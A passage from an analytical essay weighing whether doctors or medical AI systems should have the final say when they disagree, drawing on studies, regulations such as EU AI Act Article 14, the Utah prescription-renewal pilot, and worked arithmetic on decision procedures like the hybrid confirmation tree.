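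Wachter doesn't expect this advantage to last. In his September introduction, he writes that AI will ultimately learn to build an accurate problem representation from a messy, real case, which many doctors had assumed only humans could do. He still disagrees about what else doctors contribute.

### The doorman

The "doormen" in Wachter's title come from an analogy that the advertising executive Rory Sutherland popularised. A hotel decides its doorman's job is to open the door, replaces him with an automatic one, and finds out too late that he also hailed taxis, recognised regular guests and kept out trespassers. Wachter thinks the *JAMA* essay gives too little weight to the many things doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and to the likelihood that patients will keep valuing them.

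Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doctor in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, might kill people. They compare it to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which by their figures kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. They also cite studies finding that between 15 and 35 percent of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs on a standard list of medicines unsuitable for their age group.

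These figures show that doctors' mistakes are harmful, but they don't measure the value of the rest of a doctor's work, and the two sides can't settle the matter without measuring both. Emanuel and Baker-Butler could also have replied more simply that the hotel can keep its doorman and still have an automatic door. A doctor can examine patients, explain a diagnosis and comfort a family without being able to overrule the AI's recommendation, so the analogy is a better argument for employing doctors than for giving them the final decision.

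Wachter could answer that the work isn't so easy to divide, because a doctor who explains a treatment to a patient may learn something that changes which treatment is best. Still, the two camps are closer than their exchange suggests. According to Axios, Wachter and Emanuel had joined Alon Bergman in calling, also in *JAMA*, for a licensing system for autonomous medical AI, similar to the one for doctors.

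Another physician, Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, doubts that the tasks in the *JAMA* essay are the right things to measure. He points out that hospitals' quality improvement efforts often led to better results on something measurable, such as ordering a recommended test, without making patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system that supported clinicians' decisions improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed.

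The trial is a good reason to demand evidence about patients' health before giving an AI authority, but it doesn't show that clinicians should keep the final say, because they had it throughout the trial. Emanuel could even suggest that treatment failed as often as before because clinicians didn't follow good advice. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients whose clinicians could reject the AI's plan with patients whose clinicians couldn't.

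### Which risks the patient would accept

Even an AI that had every relevant fact would have to weigh the possible outcomes. In the earlier example, the doctor and the AI agreed on the chance of a torn aorta, but the doctor would give the drug and the AI would withhold it. They disagreed about how much worse one mistake was than the other, which no medical fact can settle. A patient who fears living with a badly damaged heart more than dying today might agree with the doctor, and another might agree with the AI.

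Parsons and Rodman base their case for human clinicians on the decisions that follow a diagnosis. According to UVA Research News, they argue that these decisions involve choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. They add that guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses at once or want something different from what the trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and they want a clinician who will answer for the decision.

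In her 2019 paper *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a problem about values, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. A ranking needs a standard, and she worried about systems whose standard is fixed and hidden, such as one that always puts the longest expected survival first. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 24 months with constant nausea and another gives 18 months of feeling mostly well. If the patient values a month with nausea at less than three quarters of a good month (18 divided by 24), she should choose the second treatment, but a system that ranks by survival will recommend the first to every patient.

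McDougall feared that this would bring back the paternalism that medicine has spent decades trying to leave behind, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), also worry about paternalism and connect it to opacity. A doctor who doesn't know how a system reached its recommendation will struggle to tell the patient whether it reflects the evidence or somebody's view of which risks are worth taking.

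One reply is to tell the system what the patient wants, as McDougall herself recommended. She called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals, and thought it could make decisions more respectful of patients than they are now. It could ask the woman with cancer how she feels about nausea, adjust the ranking and show her what her answer changed. Doctors don't always ask, and they can substitute their own values for the patient's without noticing. Nobody can inspect a doctor's ranking either.

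We also can't assume that patients would find a machine too cold to confide in. The actors in the AMIE study rated their conversations with the AI above those with doctors on 25 of 26 measures, many of them about empathy and communication. Tu and colleagues caution that AMIE's replies were much longer, which may have made it seem to take more trouble, but a busy doctor can't easily match their length.

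People often don't have a ready list of preferences. A patient may say that she wants to live as long as possible, then change her mind when someone describes what the treatment involves, so whoever holds that conversation influences the answer. The tests don't yet measure this well. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a later study of AMIE, compared it with 21 doctors on 100 cases that unfolded over several visits, but those cases centered on decisions covered in published guidelines. Parsons and Rodman are most concerned about patients for whom following the guideline would be a mistake.

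Someone also has to decide whose preferences the system serves. *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (Wachter, 2026) points out that patients, clinicians, hospitals, insurers and manufacturers have always wanted different things. An insurer that supplied the AI might prefer it to count an expensive scan as a harm, and the patient would see only a recommendation against scanning. But Wachter rightly calls this conflict of interest a "preexisting condition", since hospitals and insurers put pressure on human doctors too, so a patient has reason to check who is paying, whichever expert is advising her.

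The argument from values is the strongest argument for limiting the AI's authority, but it gives the last word to the patient. Doctors have a claim to it only because they are best placed to find out what the patient wants, and they could lose that claim to a system that did this better. The argument also doesn't settle disagreements about facts. If the doctor and the AI agree about how bad each outcome would be but disagree about whether the patient's aorta has torn, asking about her values won't settle which is right.

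### The same mistake in every hospital

When Millar and Kerr presented their paper in 2012, Michael Froomkin, a law professor who later co-edited *Robot Law*, objected that if every hospital relies on the same system, medicine becomes a "robot monoculture", like a country that plants one variety of potato. The system's errors become consistent across hospitals and hard to erase, a problem that doesn't show up in any single patient's case. Froomkin asked whether it might be negligent to allow such a monoculture. Blackman (2012) recorded the objection in *Dr. Watson?*, his notes from the conference.

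If all doctors defer to the same AI, its mistakes fall on the same kind of patient everywhere, whereas the doctors' own mistakes would be scattered. A patient who asks for a second opinion in another city will get the same wrong answer. The AI can still harm fewer people overall, as it would if it were wrong about 10 percent of patients and 1,000 doctors were each wrong about 30 percent of theirs.

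The AI might also get worse everywhere at once, say after a faulty update. Let *a* be its normal accuracy, *b* its accuracy while the fault lasts and *h* the accuracy of human doctors, who don't share the fault. The AI does worse than the doctors overall only if the share of time it spends in the faulty state is greater than

(*a* − *h*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose, as before, that the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctors 70 percent, and that a fault makes the AI right only half the time. The AI would have to be faulty for more than 20/40 of the year, or half of it, before patients were better off with doctors. If the doctors were right 88 percent of the time, the threshold would be 2/40, or about 18 days a year. So the danger of monoculture matters much more when the AI is only slightly better than the humans it replaces than when it is far better.

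A more serious difficulty is that a rule of always following the AI would make its mistakes hard to discover. Suppose the AI wrongly advises against a clot-dissolving drug for some group of patients, and every hospital obeys. Nobody in that group would get the drug any more, so doctors would not see those patients recover on it. When doctors can disagree with each other, some patients get one treatment and some get the other, and comparing the results can eventually show who was right.

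But disagreement among doctors makes a poor experiment, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill the patient is, and that makes the results difficult to compare. Hospitals could learn more by randomly assigning some patients to each treatment when the evidence is uncertain. They could also avoid a monoculture by using several AI systems, provided that the systems don't all learn the same mistakes from the same data. Doctors aren't very diverse either, since they attend similar medical schools and follow the same guidelines. The doctors in Thessaloniki who mistook 12 patients' torn aortas for heart attacks made a mistake that doctors everywhere make. Once engineers find an error in an AI, they can correct every copy, while retraining a profession takes years.

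Froomkin saw the difficulty with his own objection. Blackman's notes also include the question of how anyone could justify using the system with the lower success rate. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge for the sake of diversity asks today's patients to accept worse care to guard against an error that may never happen. The hospital could defend that choice, but it should say how much worse the care is.

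### Losing the skill to check

Froomkin also asked whether machines like Watson would make doctors less skilled. He developed the idea with Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They feared that the law would eventually push hospitals to rely on machines and that human expertise would then decline, leaving medicine without people able to notice the machines' mistakes or produce new knowledge for them to learn from. They wanted the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved. Kerr had therefore moved some way from the conclusion he and Millar reached in 2012, or had at least begun to address the gap they had acknowledged.

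The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so a good measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They then used the system for some examinations but not others, and the researchers looked at whether they had become worse at working without it.

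| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Without AI, in the three months before it arrived** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **Without AI, in the three months after** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **With AI, in the three months after** | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this, a few months of using it made experienced doctors noticeably worse at a task they had done thousands of times.

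The AI may not have caused the drop. This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have lowered the rate. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one, so they may have been more rushed. The last row of the table shows that even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without AI a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this if the AI's help didn't fully make up for it, but so could a heavier workload or a healthier group of patients. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have all of them work without it.

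If the effect is real, it is an awkward argument for human authority, because the Polish doctors' skills declined even though they had the last word. The system only marked spots on a screen, and the doctors decided what to do about them. Giving doctors the last word would then not protect the skills they need to use it well, but regular practice without the AI might. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a hospital could turn the AI off for a share of routine examinations or have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

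If the AI does find more adenomas, some patients whose doctors practise without it will go home with a growth it would have caught, so that those doctors can stay good enough to catch its mistakes in others. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this, if that works as well.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* uses the same worry to support the opposite conclusion. It predicts that the gap between AI and doctors will widen, partly because AI is improving and partly because doctors who use it are losing their skills. If so, a doctor's right to override will be worth less each year. Both sides can accept the Polish result and still disagree about whether it is worth keeping doctors skilled. That depends partly on how often the machine will be unavailable, since a rural hospital that loses its network connection at night still needs somebody who can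 read an electrocardiogram.

### What the professional bodies and the law say

The professional bodies are firmer about the human's role than these arguments justify, though their positions differ. The American College of Physicians comes closest to a rule about disagreements. According to the *JAMA* essay, the college would confine AI to "a supportive role" and opposes letting it take over physicians' decisions. Under that position, the AI may only advise, however good its record becomes.

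The American Medical Association's framework of August 2026, "Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine", is about the doctor's job more generally. *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (Payerchin, 2026) describes it as a list of "five enduring responsibilities", written with the Digital Medicine Society. According to Owens, they include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology. A doctor could fulfil all of these and still follow the AI in most disagreements.

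The association's chief executive, John Whyte, went further in an interview with Owens. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he said, though "today" leaves room for a different answer later. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. The woman in the rural hospital might have wanted that, if the LLM would have sent her for a scan. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the association asked for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI tools they use as intended injure patients.

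Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill that would take the law the other way. Written by the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, it would let states license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. To earn a full licence, the AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". That standard is lower than Millar and Kerr's, which requires an expert AI to be better than the average human expert. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

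Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A system that kept a drug cabinet locked even when the doctor disagreed would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement.

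Article 14 doesn't specify when an overseer should use this power. A doctor who always followed the AI would not violate the article, and a hospital could probably still ask doctors to give a reason for each override, as long as it let them go ahead. Its drafters evidently didn't think an override button would be enough, since the article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

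The same concern appears in the broader idea of *meaningful human control*, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) apply it to a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis. They say the system must let the doctor change the result, and the change must take effect. They also say the human must understand how the system makes decisions. A doctor using an opaque system while a patient is in pain may be able to override it without that understanding.

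Article 14 does not yet apply to most of the systems in this debate. The 2024 Act set a starting date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and 2 August 2026 for certain other uses, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 August 2028 at the latest for the devices and 2 December 2027 at the latest for the other uses. On either timetable, companies can still sell an AI medical device in Europe in December 2026 without meeting Article 14, although the device is already subject to other medical device rules.

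## Positions between the two: weighing, third opinions and authority by task

A *blanket rule* gives the same party authority in every disagreement. Emanuel and his co-authors come close to one in favour of the AI, and the American College of Physicians has one in favour of the doctor. A hospital could instead ask doctors to weigh the AI's recommendation against their other evidence, bring in a third expert, or decide in advance which tasks and patients go to the AI and which to the doctor.

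### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends *preemption*, the strict view that when someone is more likely than we are to get a question right, their belief should replace our own reasons. The idea comes from Joseph Raz, who used it to explain the authority of laws and orders.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. In the example of 100 patients, a doctor who always follows the AI is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements. A doctor who can't tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones, and who compromises by following it in a random half of the disagreements, is right in 17, and overall accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent. The doctor's own reasons only help if the doctor can use them to identify the patients the AI is wrong about.

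In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange applies this argument to machines and finds it appealing because an AI doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a doctor. But he rejects preemption, using three objections that other philosophers raised against preemption by human experts. The first is that an authority may have missed something the less expert person knows. The second is that people who have learned to trust a bad authority may be unable to notice that it is bad. The third is that someone who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict ends up with a belief they can't explain.

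Lange thinks all three problems are worse with AI, partly because a system shows no doubt when a case is beyond its competence. That is too strong, since some systems do report their confidence, as Watson did with its five question marks. When doctors are treating patients, the worry about missing facts matters most. A patient with a torn aorta would presumably forgive a doctor who ordered the right scan but couldn't explain why.

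Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the AI's output is a strong reason that the doctor adds to the others. In practice, the doctor follows the AI unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself (domain mismatch).
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error (undermined reliability).
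- A human or AI expert of comparable reliability disagrees with it (conflicting authority).
- The doctor has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider (novel evidence).

When none of these exceptions applies, the doctor does what Zagzebski would recommend, so the two views are closer than they sound. A defender of preemption could also accept most of the exceptions. If the AI is outside its domain or has a known bias, or if an equally good expert disagrees with it, it is doubtful whether the AI is the authority. Novel evidence is the only exception that requires the doctor to weigh her own reasons against the recommendation of a system whose authority she still accepts.

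### How new does the evidence have to be?

The condition about novel evidence is easy to meet, because it is nearly always plausible that an opaque system missed something, even if only the patient's colour or the way she holds her chest. A doctor who wanted to override the AI could claim every time that it had missed something, which would restore the permission to override that Millar and Kerr denied the emergency physician with "clear" evidence.

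A hospital could tighten the condition by counting only facts that never reached the AI. Anyone can check this afterwards by looking at whether the heart murmur was in the notes. The rule would cover a mislabelled electrocardiogram and Meehl's broken leg, but not a doctor who reads the same tracing differently.

Lange also suggests giving the AI the new fact and asking again. If its recommendation changes, the disagreement is over. If it doesn't, the doctor can no longer say the fact is new to the AI. This rule is strict because it covers everything a doctor can type. It leaves out only the hunches she can't put into words, and a hospital should check how often such hunches have been right before letting them decide anything.

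Evidence that the AI lacks can also be too weak to change the decision. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a torn aorta at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The doctor then finds that the pulses in the patient's two arms are equally strong, which the AI doesn't know. If this finding is, say, 1.5 times as common in heart attacks as in torn aortas, dividing the odds by 1.5 makes them 1 to 1, a 50 percent chance of a tear. In the earlier example, the doctor should withhold the clot-dissolving drug whenever that chance is above 10 percent. To bring it below 10 percent, the finding would have to be more than 13.5 times as common in heart attacks as in torn aortas, and stronger still if it overlapped with something the AI had already taken into account.

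So the doctor is right that the AI missed something, but she should still follow its recommendation. Nobody can expect her to do this arithmetic at three in the morning, but a hospital could do it beforehand for common disagreements and list the findings strong enough to justify an override.

Lange adds that his view would protect doctors' skills, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt this, since those doctors made the final decisions and may have lost skill anyway. Lange also concedes that few current AI systems meet his standard for deference, though he thinks some well-validated medical imaging systems come close.

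### Asking another doctor

When two doctors disagree, it is normal to ask a third. Philosophers have studied disagreement between *epistemic peers*, who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally reliable at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and take the other's about as seriously. Thomas Kelly has objected that the friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds for her answer, whatever the other friend believes.

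Kelly's point doesn't help the friends much, because neither knows who did the sum correctly. They would do better to add up the bill again or ask someone else to. If an expert AI has a better record than a doctor, the two are not peers, and a doctor who took that record seriously would have to move most of the way towards the AI's answer.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that an AI should give the second opinion on a diagnosis wherever possible. The doctor in charge can go ahead if the AI agrees, but if it disagrees, another human gives an opinion to resolve the matter. They want the efficiency of AI without losing track of who is responsible for the diagnosis.

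That is a good reason to involve another doctor, but it doesn't show that patients will do better. The second doctor may be no more accurate than the first, and two doctors with worse records than the AI could outvote it.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a procedure much like Kempt and Nagel's. A human and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second human, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

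For a yes/no question, we can work out how accurate this is. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right and *h* the share each human gets right, and assume that all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer when the AI and the first human are both right, when the AI is wrong and both humans are right, or when the first human is wrong and the other two are right. Its accuracy is therefore

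*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *h*² + *a* × (1 − *h*) × *h*.

| AI alone | Each human alone | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70% | 86.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 92.8% |

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and two doctors, judging independently, are each right 70 percent of the time, the tree is much more accurate than one doctor but less accurate than the AI. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both doctors disagree with the AI, which happens with 13 patients in 100. The doctors are right for 4.9 of these patients and the AI for 8.1, so siding with the doctors gives the hospital 3.2 fewer correct decisions per 100 patients.

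The tree beats the AI alone only when

(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, each doctor has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, each doctor has to be right more than about 91 percent of the time. The procedure therefore works best when the AI and the doctors are about equally good, and is least attractive when the AI is far better, which is also when Millar and Kerr's argument for following the AI is strongest.

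The formula also assumes that doctors' errors are independent. Doctors tend to share mistakes, so a second doctor's agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), examined six data sets and found that in five of them, humans' answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's.

*Beyond AI advice* reanalysed ten data sets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. In the four medical sets, dermatologists looked for skin cancer or endoscopists classified growths in the bowel. In the others, people tried to spot deepfake videos, fake hotel reviews and false headlines, to predict which offenders the police would arrest again, and to tell positive book and beer reviews from negative ones. The paper compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person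 sees the AI's advice and then makes the final choice. The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

The difference came from what happened after a disagreement.

| | Person who saw the AI's advice | Tie-breaker in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI right (21% of all cases)** | sided with the AI 34% of the time | sided with the AI 71% of the time |
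| **AI wrong (13% of all cases)** | rejected its answer 80% of the time | rejected its answer 47% of the time |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. This protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also missed more of its correct answers. The tie-breakers, by contrast, had not already committed to an answer.

By a rough calculation from these averages, the AI and the first human disagree on about 34 of every 100 cases. People who see the AI's advice get about 17.5 of those 34 right. The tree gets about 21 right, as would someone who always followed the AI. In these data, the tree does better than humans who take advice, but on average hardly better than the AI itself.

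In all six of the companion paper's data sets, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three humans, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues still recommend it where the law or the public requires a human to approve each decision, which is sensible. A hospital that adopts it for this reason should admit that it may be giving up some accuracy.

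The researchers only simulated the tree, by combining answers that people had given separately. In a hospital, the second doctor would probably guess that they had been consulted because of a disagreement, and might find it awkward to side with a machine against a colleague. The procedure also needed a tie-breaker in 20 to 49 percent of cases, which is a lot of extra work even where there is time for a third opinion.

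Choosing the tie-breaker carefully helps. In the five data sets where the same people answered with and without advice, the weakest third did 17 percentage points better with a tie-breaker from the strongest third than with the AI's advice. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the first doctor 70, using a tie-breaker when they disagree beats following the AI if the tie-breaker is right more than about 79 percent of the time. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors and the AI handle the cases they agree on and send the rest to its best cardiologist.

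The tree can also account for unequal harms. Most AI systems produce a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a yes. If the hospital sets the AI to flag a torn aorta whenever the chance is above 10 percent, the AI will flag many more patients, and two doctors will have to agree before any flagged patient can have the clot-dissolving drug.

A simple vote still doesn't account for how sure each expert is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions under which combining a weaker human's judgments with a stronger AI's, weighted by confidence, could improve on the AI's alone. The human and the AI must each tend to be right more often when they are more confident, and they must find different cases difficult. A doctor who is equally sure about everything contributes no more under this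 method than in a simple vote.

### Giving each case to whoever is better at it

A hospital could avoid many disagreements by deciding beforehand who handles which cases. Computer scientists call one version of this *learning to defer*. For each new case, a program estimates whether the AI or the human is more likely to be right about cases like it, and assigns the case accordingly.

Suppose the AI and the doctor have the same overall records as before, but 20 of the 100 patients have an unusual combination of symptoms.

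| | Patients | AI right | Doctor right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Usual symptoms** | 80 | 76 | 54 |
| **Unusual symptoms** | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| **All** | 100 | 90 | 70 |

If the hospital gives the unusual patients to the doctor and the rest to the AI, 92 patients get the right decision, more than with either expert alone. The doctor has authority over a fifth of the patients despite a much worse overall record. The rule satisfies Millar and Kerr's demand for a systematic criterion, because the hospital states it in advance and can test it.

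The data are hard to get. The hospital needs to know how well both the AI and the doctors perform on each kind of case, which requires cases where someone later established the truth. In the table, the doctor judges 80 percent of the unusual patients correctly and the AI 70 percent. With independent samples, each expert would have to judge about 150 unusual patients before a gap of that size was twice its standard error, the usual rough test that a difference isn't just chance. If only one patient in five is unusual, finding 150 takes about 750 patients, and the hospital might have to start again when the company updates the AI. Berger and colleagues point out that the confirmation tree doesn't need this record of past performance.

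There may also be no useful category to find, just as none emerged from the eight studies in which clinicians beat a formula. The cases with unusual features on which doctors have matched or beaten AI would be a reasonable place to start looking.

The category must also be one that people can recognise before they know the answer. "Patients with a torn aorta" would not work, because the doctor and the AI disagree about whether the woman in the rural hospital has one. "Patients whose chest pain spreads to the back" would work, provided someone has asked where the pain spreads.

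### Levels of autonomy

Dividing authority by task is simpler than dividing it by patient. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for AI in hospitals and clinics. The examples here apply it to the woman with chest pain.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A0** | Provide information | Display her earlier test results |
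| **A1** | Give advice | Recommend a chest scan |
| **A2** | Prepare an action that a human must approve | Fill in the scan order for the doctor to sign |
| **A3** | Act within set limits without approval for each case | Order the scan itself |
| **A4** | Manage care over time and adapt its plan | Run her treatment from admission onwards |

The level applies to a particular task and action, so the same system could be at A3 for ordering scans and at A1 for recommending drugs. This suits the rural hospital, where an unnecessary scan would waste some time but the wrong drug could kill a patient.

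Liu and Liu draw their most important boundary between A2 and A3. If the doctor is busy with another patient, a scan waits for a signature at A2 but goes ahead at A3. An AI whose recommendation stands unless a doctor vetoes it within sixty seconds is therefore at A3, even though the doctor can stop it. Describing both arrangements as having "a human in the loop" hides this difference.

Liu and Liu also propose a written record of what each system may do and under what conditions, and a *safety case*, a documented argument that the evidence justifies giving the system that much authority. If those conditions are no longer met, the hospital should be able to move the system down a level or suspend it. They describe higher autonomy as optional and say independent researchers still need to test whether people can apply the scale consistently. The scale makes it easier to state how much authority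 an AI has, but a hospital still has to decide how well an AI must have performed to be given each level.

### Licences for AI

Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel address that question for what they call autonomous clinical AI in their *JAMA* article of April 2026. According to Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, they define this as agents that decide on care "without per-case clinician review". They propose that such systems qualify much as doctors do.

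Bergman described the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. It would have to hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its licence, and the licence would expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it.

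The exams are the weakest part of this plan, because they use written cases in which someone has already gathered the facts. The supervised period is a better test. Bergman also wants each hospital to check an AI's performance on its own patients, and cites a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning against relying on the vendor's figures. That check is valuable because an AI can meet the definition of an expert in one hospital but not in another.

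The plan would need an act of Congress to create a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight. The Cicero Institute's rival bill for state legislatures is much less demanding. According to Nonalgorithmic, a state would have 90 days to decide on an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An AI could then gain authority because a government office was slow, which is hard to defend if authority is supposed to rest on a record.

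The American Medical Association opposes treating an AI as a physician at all (*Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*). But Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the association's October framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence, which suggests that AI could gain such authority with enough evidence.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has already given an AI authority over one task. In January 2026, the state signed a 12-month agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient chooses from about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, answers a few questions and pays $4. The AI can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed.

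Doctronic gives its AI authority in stages. At first, the company's doctors review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This covers the first 250 requests in each group of medicines according to Nonalgorithmic, or the first 250 patients according to Healthesystems. For the next 1,000, they review the AI's decisions afterwards. The AI then works on its own and calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

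A doctor's disagreement with the AI has a different effect at each stage. When doctors review every renewal beforehand, a doctor who disagrees can stop the renewal. When they review renewals afterwards, the patient may already have the drug. In the last stage there is usually no disagreement, because no doctor has looked at the case. The AI's rules for calling a clinician can catch problems its designers expected, but not cases where the AI is wrong and has no sign of it. A pharmacist might catch such an error if something about the prescription looks odd.

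The AI may also lack facts that a family doctor would have. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the benefits of access against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This is the right comparison because a hurried doctor may not read the record either.

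In its letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported that the department declined to end the pilot. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had pilots with three more companies by October.

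Of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. It may have been properly cautious, or many patients may have given up or asked for something it couldn't provide. The case for giving it more authority depends on which explanation is right. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents on record posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

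Doctronic also says that its AI agrees with human doctors 97 percent of the time. Agreement is a reasonable measure of quality for routine renewals, which doctors presumably almost always get right, but a poor one for an AI that is supposed to be better than doctors. In the example of 100 patients, the AI that is right 90 percent of the time agrees with the doctor about only 66 of them. An AI that copied all the doctor's answers, including the mistakes, would agree about all 100 and be right about 70. The supervised period in Bergman's plan could have the same flaw if the reviewing clinicians counted every disagreement with them as an error. To find out whether an AI deserves authority over doctors, a regulator would have to score both against what later turned out to be wrong with the patient.

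## What a better average record shows about a single disagreement

Suppose a regulator has scored an AI and a doctor in this way on the same patients, and the AI has the better average. The two now disagree about a new patient, and nobody knows yet what is wrong with her. They agreed about most of the patients used to calculate the averages, so it isn't obvious how much we can infer about her case from the AI's better average.

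### From two averages to one disagreement

Take the four groups in the earlier table of 100 patients. Let *b* be the share of patients both experts got right, *x* the share only the AI got right and *y* the share only the human got right. The AI's average record is then *a* = *b* + *x*, and the human's is *h* = *b* + *y*. The patients both got right count equally towards the two averages, so they cancel when we subtract:

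*a* − *h* = *x* − *y*.

If an AI is right about 90 patients in 100 and a human expert is right about 70, the AI must be right in 20 more of their disagreements than the human, because when they agree they are either both right or both wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, always siding with the AI when they disagree is therefore better than always siding with the human. This holds for any number of possible answers, whether or not the experts' errors are independent, and it is the soundest part of Millar and Kerr's reasoning from averages.

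A lead of 20 could mean 20 wins to 0, or 30 to 10, and the averages don't tell us which. On a yes/no question, these are the two extremes and the case in between that the earlier table assumed:

| When the AI is wrong, the human is | Only AI right | Only human right | AI's share of the disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Never right** | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| **Right as often as usual (independent errors)** | 27 | 7 | 79% |
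| **Always right** | 30 | 10 | 75% |

So with these records the AI is right in at least three quarters of the disagreements. A hospital can narrow the range by counting how often the two disagree, which it can do without ever learning who was right. If they disagree about a share *d* of patients, the AI is right in

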